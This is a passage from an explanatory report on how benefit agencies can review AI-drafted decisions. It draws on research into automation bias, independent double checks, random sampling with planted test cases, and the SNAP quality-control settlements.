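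The radiologists who answered first also made little use of the second step. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the system's. They rated its help as useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people prefer to avoid the effort of reopening a finished analysis. Confidence may also matter. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 answers from 27 people who had disagreed with an AI system. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to adopt its answer, even after accounting for which of the two was right. A reviewer who is sure of a wrong first conclusion may therefore keep it after seeing a correct summary.

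In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of making people think before they accept advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system was right about the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. A further group saw no suggestions.

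| Share who identified the right ingredient | No suggestion | Immediate suggestion | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures where the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the system was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who never saw its suggestion. Their overall score hardly rose, so they must have done worse when the system was right. A rough calculation from the table puts their success on those pictures at 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three ways of making people think first, so the result does not show that recording a first answer works best.

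The group with no suggestions, which was the nearest to a blind review, did best where the system was wrong but worst overall. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly reports that, on questions where an AI system was wrong, tutors and lay people making decisions about teaching were wrong significantly more often if they had seen its suggestion. Tutors who saw the system's answer without an explanation were wrong on 66% of these questions, and lay people on about 76%.

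A more recent trial better supports showing the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 doctors to diagnose patients from written cases with the help of a specially instructed version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered using ordinary reference works, then saw the model's analysis and could revise. The second group scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards, so these doctors did change their minds. The group that saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the group that saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on.

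The model alone scored 87%, so doctors who followed it usually gained. Everett and colleagues do not report separately how each group did when the model was wrong. An agency worried about errors caused by advice would need those results. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 12.

Their trial also had a fault that an agency could easily copy. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the model was supposed to analyse the case independently, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. An agency that uses a provisional-answer design should therefore have the software produce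 its advice before the reviewer answers, and hide that advice until the reviewer has saved a conclusion.

Prompts to think first can also make automation bias worse. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research that found this effect, and links it to doctors' fatigue with repeated alerts. A caseworker who has to record a provisional answer forty times a morning might soon enter "refuse" by habit just to see the advice.

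### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long required a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse compares the medicine with the doctor's order without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains 5 millilitres of the right drug. The approval screen in Mrs Brandt's office primes the reviewer similarly.

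*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, draws on a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses nearly always did the required double check but hardly ever did it independently. Observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a Sydney children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these. The nurses did 36 independent checks and 3,296 primed ones. The other 231 doses got an incomplete check or none. The nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others.

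Since 99% of the completed double checks were primed, this result provides almost no evidence about independent ones. The checks were also not assigned at random, so if nurses skipped them mainly for doses they thought were safe, the comparison would understate the benefit of checking. Where a double check was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to do one and 37 when they did not, even though nearly all these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for a second look may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for.

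In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and their colleagues (2018) removed the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation with planted errors. According to *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, double checking was clearly better at catching a vial of the wrong drug and had a smaller advantage for a dose that nurses had to calculate from the patient's weight. Only 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs found the dosing error, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs.

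The two studies are compatible. Douglass and colleagues showed that a second nurse can find errors the first would have missed, at least in a simulation. The Sydney observers found no measurable benefit from a required second check on busy wards. Independence may explain part of the difference, but neither study compared independent checks with primed ones, and a simulation differs from a ward in many other ways.

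*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much independent checking helps. In this randomised trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had caught 66.3% and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 89%.

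Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from double checking, which raised their detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among less experienced nurses, the rate was 67.0% with a double check and 73.0% without one, a difference that was not significant. These nurses found considerably more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, a sign of social loafing. An agency that pairs two new caseworkers might therefore gain very little, even if it hides each one's conclusion from the other.

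Nurses sometimes prime each other for reasons other than carelessness. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, nurses used primed checks to get the two required signatures when they lacked staff or time. Some nurses also saw no point in repeating a full check on a familiar patient whose dose had not changed for days. Benefit officials who see many similar claims could easily reason the same way.

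Some hospitals have responded by checking less. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after the end of mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines and found no increase in errors or deaths. Where the first person's answer mostly primes the second checker, removing the second check may do little harm. But second opinions can help in hospitals. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports on CHARMED, a randomised trial in which systematic cross-checking between emergency doctors reduced medical errors.

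A precise instruction can make a second check much more effective. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, summarises a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity details. For Mrs Brandt's claim, the equivalent would be an instruction to find the passage in the file that states on how many days a month she can walk 100 metres. That would be more useful than a box labelled "evidence checked", because a reviewer could not follow the instruction using a summary that gives only a distance.

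### Two readers and a third opinion

Breast-cancer screening provides the best large-scale evidence on having two people decide separately. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's X-rays, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Only some screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using data on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, second readers who could see that decision agreed in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% for those who could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. Second readers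 apparently copied some of the first readers' decisions to recall, and because the two readers then agreed, a third reader did not review those decisions.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch screening programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, without asking a third reader. Hiding the first decision had a different effect in that programme.

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
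|---|---|---|
| England, third opinion: women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| England, third opinion: women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Netherlands, no third opinion: women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Netherlands, no third opinion: share of cancers found by screening | 83.1% | 75.5% |

In the Netherlands, having the second reader decide independently led to more recalls, which found more cancers but also worried more healthy women. In England, the third opinion filtered out some of the additional disagreements, so recalls fell slightly while detection stayed about the same. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when their decisions were hidden. The English comparison was not randomised, so the centres may have differed in other ways, but Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may decide differently when they expect a colleague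 to see their decision.

A benefit agency that has two officials decide each claim separately faces a similar choice. If it grants the benefit whenever either official would, it will correct more wrong refusals but also make more wrong awards. A third official can reduce both kinds of error, but only in claims where the first two disagree. Readers in England disagreed about fewer than 4% of women, largely because most women are plainly healthy. Two officials assessing how far people with arthritis can walk would probably disagree much more often, and the agency would need enough third officials to decide those claims.

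### What to hide from a benefits reviewer

The English screening software hides the first reader's decision from the second reader by showing the word "Entered" in its place. This works because the decision is a single item and hiding it doesn't change the X-ray. In a benefit office, however, the system's advice is spread across the screen and may have determined which evidence the official sees.

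If Mrs Brandt's agency hides the proposed refusal and the draft letter but leaves the summary visible, the reviewer's first conclusion may match the draft only because both are based on the same half of one sentence. The log would still record the reviewer's conclusion as independent. This is worse than an ordinary approval because managers would have more reason to trust it.

The EDPS explains that before a system makes a suggestion, it has usually selected which data to treat as relevant and drawn inferences from them, so its output depends on earlier choices that the official never sees. To make a review blind, the agency therefore has to hide highlighted passages and any ordering of documents by supposed relevance, as well as the final recommendation. Otherwise, a reviewer who opens just the first five of thirty documents sees only evidence that the software ranked highest. The drafter's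 notes can also reveal the outcome, as can a queue that contains only refusals.

The reviewer instead needs the source documents, in a plain order such as by date. These should include images of the original pages, because text that software extracts from a bad scan may be missing the words the reviewer is looking for. For example, a search for "walk" finds nothing on page 41 if the software misread the word as "wolk".

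A document that never reached the agency will be missing even from the complete file. In the version of the claim with a missing hospital report, the only trace of the report is the consultant's name on Mrs Brandt's form. The reviewer needs that form, an instruction to compare the doctors named on it with the reports in the file, and permission to phone the hospital, because a reviewer who notices the gap can otherwise only guess what is missing.

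Hiding the advice also removes useful help, such as a correct warning that a medical certificate has expired. A provisional-answer design gives reviewers this help after they have reached a conclusion. They may still ignore some of it, as the radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers suggests. The agency could require a written reason whenever the first conclusion and the advice still conflict. For important findings, Fogliato and colleagues propose something similar or a second radiologist's opinion, but they did not test either.

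Reviewers may also look at the draft before reaching their own conclusion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let second readers see the first reader's assessment. An official with a long queue would have good reason to look early, since the summary takes a minute to read and the file takes much longer. The software can lock the draft until the reviewer saves a conclusion, but a colleague can still mention what it says.

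### What a full second decision costs

The measured differences in time are modest. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray on average whether they answered before or after seeing the advice. Doctors who answered first took about 11.5 minutes per case, roughly a minute longer than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to about a minute and a half and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not fully followed the instructions. Independent double checks by nurses took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than single checks.

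A benefit agency should expect a much larger increase in review time than the radiologists had. They looked at the same X-ray in both groups, so only the order of the steps changed, whereas an official who now approves letters from a summary would have to start reading files. Suppose an official without software needs 60 minutes to decide a claim like Mrs Brandt's. With software, the drafter needs 15 minutes and the approving official 5, which saves 40 minutes. If a blind reviewer needs 45 minutes to read the file and reach a conclusion, the total is back to 60 minutes. The official with forty approvals to finish in a morning would need 30 hours to review them this way.

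This is a strong objection to a blind review of every claim, but it depends on what the agency did before. If a second official also read the whole file, the old process took 105 minutes, and software with a blind review still saves 45 minutes. If the agency saved time only because officials stopped reading the evidence, it never made the same decision in less time.

Quick checks also take staff time. In the Sydney hospital, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. The researchers estimated that required checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. The procedure had no measurable effect on errors. Spending five minutes approving a letter from its own summary may be a similarly poor use of an official's time.

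An agency can spend less time on blind review by using it for only some claims, or by limiting it to the question that decides the claim. In Mrs Brandt's case, the reviewer could read all the medical documents from the past year, answer only whether she can walk 100 metres on most days, and leave the payment calculation to an ordinary check. If this took 15 minutes, drafting and review together would take half as long as the old process. The agency would have to fix the question and the types of document in advance, because software that picked the pages for each claim might leave out page 41 again.

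## Sampling decisions and testing the reviewers

A blind review of every claim could use up most of the time the software saved, so an agency has to choose which decisions to check. Checking only the doubtful ones, such as claims the software flagged or claims where the official rejected its proposal, would miss Mrs Brandt's refusal, which the software proposed without a warning and the drafter accepted.

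### Decisions where the official and the software agreed

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 decisions and its officials depart from the software's proposed outcome in 500 of them. In the other 9,500 the official and the software agreed, and 190 of these decisions (2%) are wrong. If the agency reviews only the 500 departures, it will learn whether officials were right to overrule the software, but it will find none of the 190 errors. Any decision in which an official accepted a wrong proposal is among the 9,500, including one where the official refused a claim as proposed because no warning about a missing document appeared.

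Reviewing only decisions that depart from the software's proposals also gives officials a reason to accept those proposals, because they can expect a reviewer's questions only when they overrule the software.

Flags can miss errors in a similar way. If a program drops half of the physiotherapist's sentence, its summary and proposed refusal are still consistent, so nothing triggers a flag. An agency might try to get around this by running the software several times in slightly different ways and reviewing only the cases where the answers differ. Yorke (2026) tested a similar approach in *Beyond accuracy*, having eight set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4o each sort the same 1,199 questions from British MPs to the prime minister into 21 policy topics. All eight agreed on roughly 900 questions, but on 191 of these their shared answer differed from the human coders' choice.

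The default set-up disagreed with the human coders on about 365 questions in all, though some of the human labels may be wrong. More than half of its apparent errors were therefore among the questions that such an agency would never review. Sending low-confidence answers to a person was also unreliable, because the same threshold flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41% in another. The way Yorke extracted the confidence scores may explain part of that difference.

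To find errors of this kind, the agency has to draw decisions at random from those where the official and the software agreed, and have someone review each one blind.

### How many decisions to draw

If a share p of the agreed decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and n at 149, this is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. A sample of 149 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision, and on average it will include three. That is enough to discover a problem, but the agency would need roughly 750 decisions to estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point.

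An agency can use the same formula to interpret a sample with no errors. If 1% of decisions were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. An agency that finds no errors in 300 decisions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%, which in this example could still mean up to 95 wrong decisions.

An agency with a million decisions needs about the same sample of 149 as one with 10,000, because the caseload barely affects the required sample size when the sample is a small part of it. But a general sample can easily miss a fault that affects only one type of claim. Suppose the software misreads physiotherapy notes, 1% of claims rely on those notes, and a fifth of those claims are decided wrongly. These errors then affect 0.2% of all claims, and the agency would need 1,497 randomly chosen decisions for a 95% chance of including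 at least one of them. If it sampled only claims with physiotherapy notes, it would need 14. An agency that has just changed its software, or has had complaints about one type of evidence, should therefore sample the affected claims separately.

If each blind review takes 45 minutes, as assumed earlier, reviewing 149 decisions would take about 112 hours, or three weeks' work for one official. That is a small workload for an agency with 10,000 decisions.

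All these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half, a sample of 149 has a 78% chance of producing a reported error, and the agency would need a sample of 299 to restore the chance to 95%. Finding no errors in 300 decisions would then put the upper limit on the error rate near 2% instead of 1%. No sample is large enough if reviewers see only the software's summary.

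False alarms inflate the measured error rate. If 2% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer also objects to 2% of the correct ones, about half of the decisions it flags will be correct.

### Planted test cases

An agency can find out how many errors its reviewers recognise by giving them cases whose errors it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection. Software occasionally adds the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener either stops the bag or lets it through, then learns that the threat was a test. The employer gets a detection rate for each screener, which it could not get from real threats because they are so rare.

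Benefit agencies do not seem to have published comparable results, so the evidence for using planted claims comes from airports and from the experiments with planted errors described earlier. An agency would put a prepared claim in the reviewer's queue, with a plausible draft and a summary that leaves something out. It would also have to stop the test claim from producing a payment or entering the official statistics.

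Some of the test claims should contain no error. Otherwise, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The study of teaching videos measured false alarms as well as caught errors, and an agency should do the same.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can then be used to correct the error rate found in the sample. If reviewers report that 1.2% of the agreed decisions are wrong, and they catch 60% of planted errors, the true rate is probably closer to 2%. This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and the main objection to the method is that they may not be. At airports, a projected weapon may look unlike a real one lying under a laptop, and screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before. An invented claimant's file might give the test away by being too neat, with no duplicate pages or crooked scans.

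The agency could make the test files realistic by using old claims in which a tribunal later found a mistake, with names and dates changed. But somebody noticed those mistakes, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has found.

People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If one claim in ten is a test but only one real claim in fifty contains an error, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and their score will be too high. A lower proportion of tests reduces this problem but takes longer to produce a usable result. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%, which is too wide for ranking colleagues. If the whole office catches 150 of 200, the interval is about 69% to 81%.

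This also affects whether staff will trust the tests. Officials who discover secret tests may feel that their managers are trying to trap them, and may look for signs of a test instead of reading the evidence. If a poor score could lead to discipline, they have a reason to warn each other about test claims and to object whenever they are unsure. An agency would do better to announce that it uses tests, tell each reviewer privately what they missed, and judge the procedure by the combined results. If 30 of 40 reviewers miss page 41, the approval screen is a more likely cause than carelessness. Private feedback may also improve reviews, since participants in the simulated plant kept up their checking when they expected individual feedback.

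### Quality control in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, has long used random samples to review decisions. Its records show what can happen when an agency reviews its own decisions.

State agencies decide who receives SNAP benefits and how much. Every month they draw a random sample of the households they pay. State reviewers re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they can discover a job that is missing from the file. The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), then rechecks some of these cases. The results of both reviews determine the state's error rate, as Harden, a USDA audit official, explained to the Senate.

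The rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits paid, not counting errors below a tolerance ($56 in 2024). It was 10.62% nationally in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Most of these errors are unintentional, so the rate does not measure fraud. A separate measure covers eligible people whom a state wrongly refused, so a refusal like Mrs Brandt's would not raise this rate.

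*FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), a report by the USDA Office of Inspector General, examined these reviews in eight states. In all eight, private consultants, internal committees or both had looked for ways to explain away errors that reviewers had found, instead of reporting them. The inspectors blamed conflicting interests, because states risked penalties if they reported their errors accurately and could earn bonuses if they reported fewer. FNS had paid more than $220 million in bonuses since 2004 and imposed almost $27 million in penalties.

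Re-examining only the cases that reviewers marked as errors biases the reported error rate, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases and report 80 errors, of which 10 are false alarms, and miss another 20 errors. The true error rate is 9%. A committee then re-examines only the 80 reported errors and correctly removes the 10 false alarms. The reported rate falls from 8% to 7%, further from the truth, although every change was right. To avoid this, the committee would also have to re-examine some of the cases that reviewers had passed.

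FNS objected that the inspectors had examined only 80 of 8,936 cases in one sample and 60 of 3,167 in another. The inspectors replied that they had chosen the cases at random. That is a good answer, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the total it covers. Still, 80 cases give only a rough estimate of how common a fault is. FNS also complained that the inspectors had not considered other reasons why error rates fell. The inspectors had attributed the falls mainly to the consultants because most came soon after a state hired one. That timing would be fairly weak evidence by itself, but the inspectors also found no evidence that training or better computer systems were responsible.

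Later legal settlements provided stronger evidence. In the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the state agency admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The reviewers told their supervisors that these methods lacked integrity. The agency admitted that its quality-control manager then pressured and intimidated them into complying. The reviewers said they were threatened with dismissal, bad performance reviews and the loss of permission to work from home. Virginia received bonuses for three years based on the results.

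Wisconsin reached a similar settlement. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, it had also left verifying information out of the documents it gave USDA. A federal reviewer has no stake in the state's bonus but sees only what someone else passed on, like the official who approves Mrs Brandt's letter from a summary.

By the time Louisiana settled, the government had recovered more than $36 million. The Justice Department listed Texas and Alaska among the earlier cases. Mississippi later had to repay $5 million. The Northside Sun, a local newspaper, reported that the state had paid the same consultant $463,000. The consultant and her company agreed to pay $751,571 to resolve allegations that they had caused states to submit false data, according to the Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*.

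Data problems extended beyond the states that settled. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that the department found them in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for 2015. Random sampling did not prevent this, because the bias entered after the states had drawn their samples.

### When the error rate sets the bill

Congress has since given states a much stronger financial interest in their error rates. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under a 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, most states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of it from October 2027. Their share is 5% for error rates below 8%, 10% for rates between 8% and 10%, and 15% for higher rates, according to WLRN's *Is Florida's high SNAP error rate by design?* (2026). The first charge depends on a state's rate for 2025 or 2026, whichever is lower. In late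 2026, Congress was discussing whether to delay the charges.

According to KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026), Arizona's error rate was 10.8% in 2025, and the state agency expects it to fall to 8%. At that rate, Arizona would lose nearly $150 million in federal funding, or $223 million if the rate did not improve. The smaller sum is about two-thirds of the total bonuses FNS paid to all states between 2004 and the 2015 audit.

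Because the charge rises in steps, a few cases can decide it. Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year in benefits and reviews 1,000 households that all receive the same amount. One household that should have received nothing adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. If that moves the rate from 5.9% to 6%, the state owes $50 million. Chance can also move the measured rate across a threshold. If the rate were just the share of wrong cases, a state with a true rate of 6.5% would have about a one-in-four chance of measuring less than 6% in a sample of that size. A reviewer deciding whether a doubtful case counts as an error may know how much money the state could owe as a result.

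The law can also reward a high error rate, because states above 13.3% may have the charge postponed for up to two years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* and the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* both criticise this exception, although only the first calls on Congress to delay the charges. The Cato Institute cites reporting from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland as signs that officials might keep error rates high to qualify. Neither these allegations nor the earlier settlements, which concerned bonuses under the old rules, prove that a state is biasing its reviews now.

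States can legitimately lower their error rates by correcting mistakes before they pay. Indiana has funded 65 positions for a central team that reviews additional cases before authorising benefits, and Virginia is creating a 14-person team to correct errors before federal reviewers select cases. Such teams reduce real errors as long as they cannot know which cases the sample will include. But a state can also lower its rate by demanding more proof and refusing more people, since wrongful refusals do not count towards it. KJZZ reports that Arizona removed a much higher percentage of participants than any other state while citing the need to reduce its error rate, though this does not show how many of those people were eligible.

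Early figures from the states need care. The Cato Institute reports a preliminary rate of 6.48% for Arizona in 2026, based on data through June that USDA has not verified. Arizona forecasts 8% in its budget request, apparently for the same year. Under the law, Arizona would pay 5% of the benefit costs at the first rate and 10% at the second.

An agency outside SNAP can have the same conflict on a smaller scale if its quality reviewers report to the manager whose results they measure. The Dutch director who sat on the board that received warnings about their own division was in a similar position. The reviewing unit should therefore report to someone who has no accuracy or productivity target for the decisions it checks. Reviewers' pay and appraisals should not depend on the error rate. Reviewers also need a way to report pressure to someone other than their manager, which might have helped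 those in Virginia.

Someone outside the unit should draw the sample, record why any case drops out, and recheck both the cases reviewers passed and those they found wrong. The recheck should start from the original documents, without the first reviewer's conclusion. The USDA Office of Inspector General went further and recommended that FNS consider having federal staff or a third party do all the reviews, if the benefits justified the cost. This would remove the state's influence over the findings, but the federal government would have to staff the interviews and file reviews that states do now.

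### Ordinary review of unflagged cases

The new charges have also made states interested in using AI to find errors before they pay benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal records of real errors to simulate three ways of choosing what experienced staff should check. Chohlas-Wood assumed how well an AI system would work rather than testing one.

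In the AI-only approach, a language model compares each case file with the official's entries and flags possible discrepancies, and staff check only these flags. In the risk-based approach, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search the highest-ranked cases without being told where to look. In the combined approach, staff check all the flags, then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

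| Assumption | Checking an AI flag | Ordinary check of one part of a case |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it can reach | Only those visible in the file | Any error in that part |
| Chance that the AI flags such an error | 80% | Not applicable |
| Chance that staff correct it | 80% | 50% |
| Staff time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The simulation also assumed that 80% of the flags marked real errors. Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at 6% or more, the AI-only approach brought 19 below that threshold, the risk-based approach 25 and the combined approach 26. Where the last two both succeeded, the risk-based approach typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined approach.

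An invented example shows why the ordinary checks helped. Suppose 100 cases contain one error each. In 70, the error is visible in the file, such as a wage that an official copied wrongly from a payslip. In the other 30, it is not visible because the person never mentioned a second job. The AI flags 56 of the 70 visible errors, and staff correct about 45 of those. The cases without a flag contain 44 errors, 14 that the AI missed and 30 that it could not have detected. If staff then search these cases and correct half of the errors, they fix another 22. That brings the total to about 67, compared with 45 from checking flags alone and 50 from ordinary checks of every case.

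In the combined approach, however, staff don't search flagged cases for other errors. If they wrongly dismiss a flag, or correct the flagged error but miss a second one, an error remains. When Chohlas-Wood lowered the AI's detection rate to 60%, the combined approach still brought 25 jurisdictions below 6%. When staff corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, it brought 24 below that level. A version in which staff also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 below it, but usually cost more.

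The advantage of ordinary checks depends heavily on assuming that they find half of all errors, including income that leaves no trace in the file. Staff could hardly do that by looking at the same documents for ten minutes, and would need another source, such as employers' wage records or a telephone call. The simulation also assumes that staff search an unflagged case as carefully as they would without the software. Officials might search less carefully when they see no flag, since the students in the simulated flight tasks missed far more events when their automated aid failed to announce them.

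Other simplifications make the threshold easier to reach. The public records leave out households that were not eligible at all, so most jurisdictions start with a lower error rate than their official one. For the approaches that use ordinary checks, the calculation also uses hindsight to pick the best set of items to check. The cost comparison leaves out the software. The ranking of the three approaches stayed mostly the same when Chohlas-Wood changed one assumption at a time, but the number of jurisdictions that could get their error rate below 6% with AI flags alone ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

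Reviewing the riskiest unflagged cases is an efficient way to find and correct errors, but it does not show how many remain, because those cases are not typical. A state would still need a random sample to estimate that number.

### What states are buying

US states are already spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems, according to Marketplace, an American radio programme. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), advocates said there was little evidence of safeguards.

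Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that Michigan uses a tool to read cases line by line before the state pays. In early results that Blake draws from a Proof News investigation, the tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a case. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The state says an official remains responsible for every decision, but that does not show how carefully the official reads a case the tool hasn't flagged.

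Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score. SAS says the software helped officials identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully working in early 2027. The published results from Michigan and Nevada cover the errors the tools found but not how many they missed, so nobody can tell whether $150,000 is most of the total or a small part of it.

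Florida's legislature provided $4 million for a contractor to analyse decisions with machine learning. The state's unofficial average error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61%, which WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) presents as a sign that the effort backfired. But the rise can't show whether the software works, because the figures cover decisions up to May 2026, before the state signed the contract on 11 September.

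All four states could measure what their tools miss by using reviews they already do. Cases enter the federal sample at random, whether or not the software flagged them, and state reviewers interview the households as well as read the files. If a state recorded whether its tool had flagged each sampled case, it could count the wrong payments the tool missed. It would also have to record the errors that officials corrected after a flag, because those no longer appear as errors in the sample, and leaving them out would understate how many errors the tool catches.
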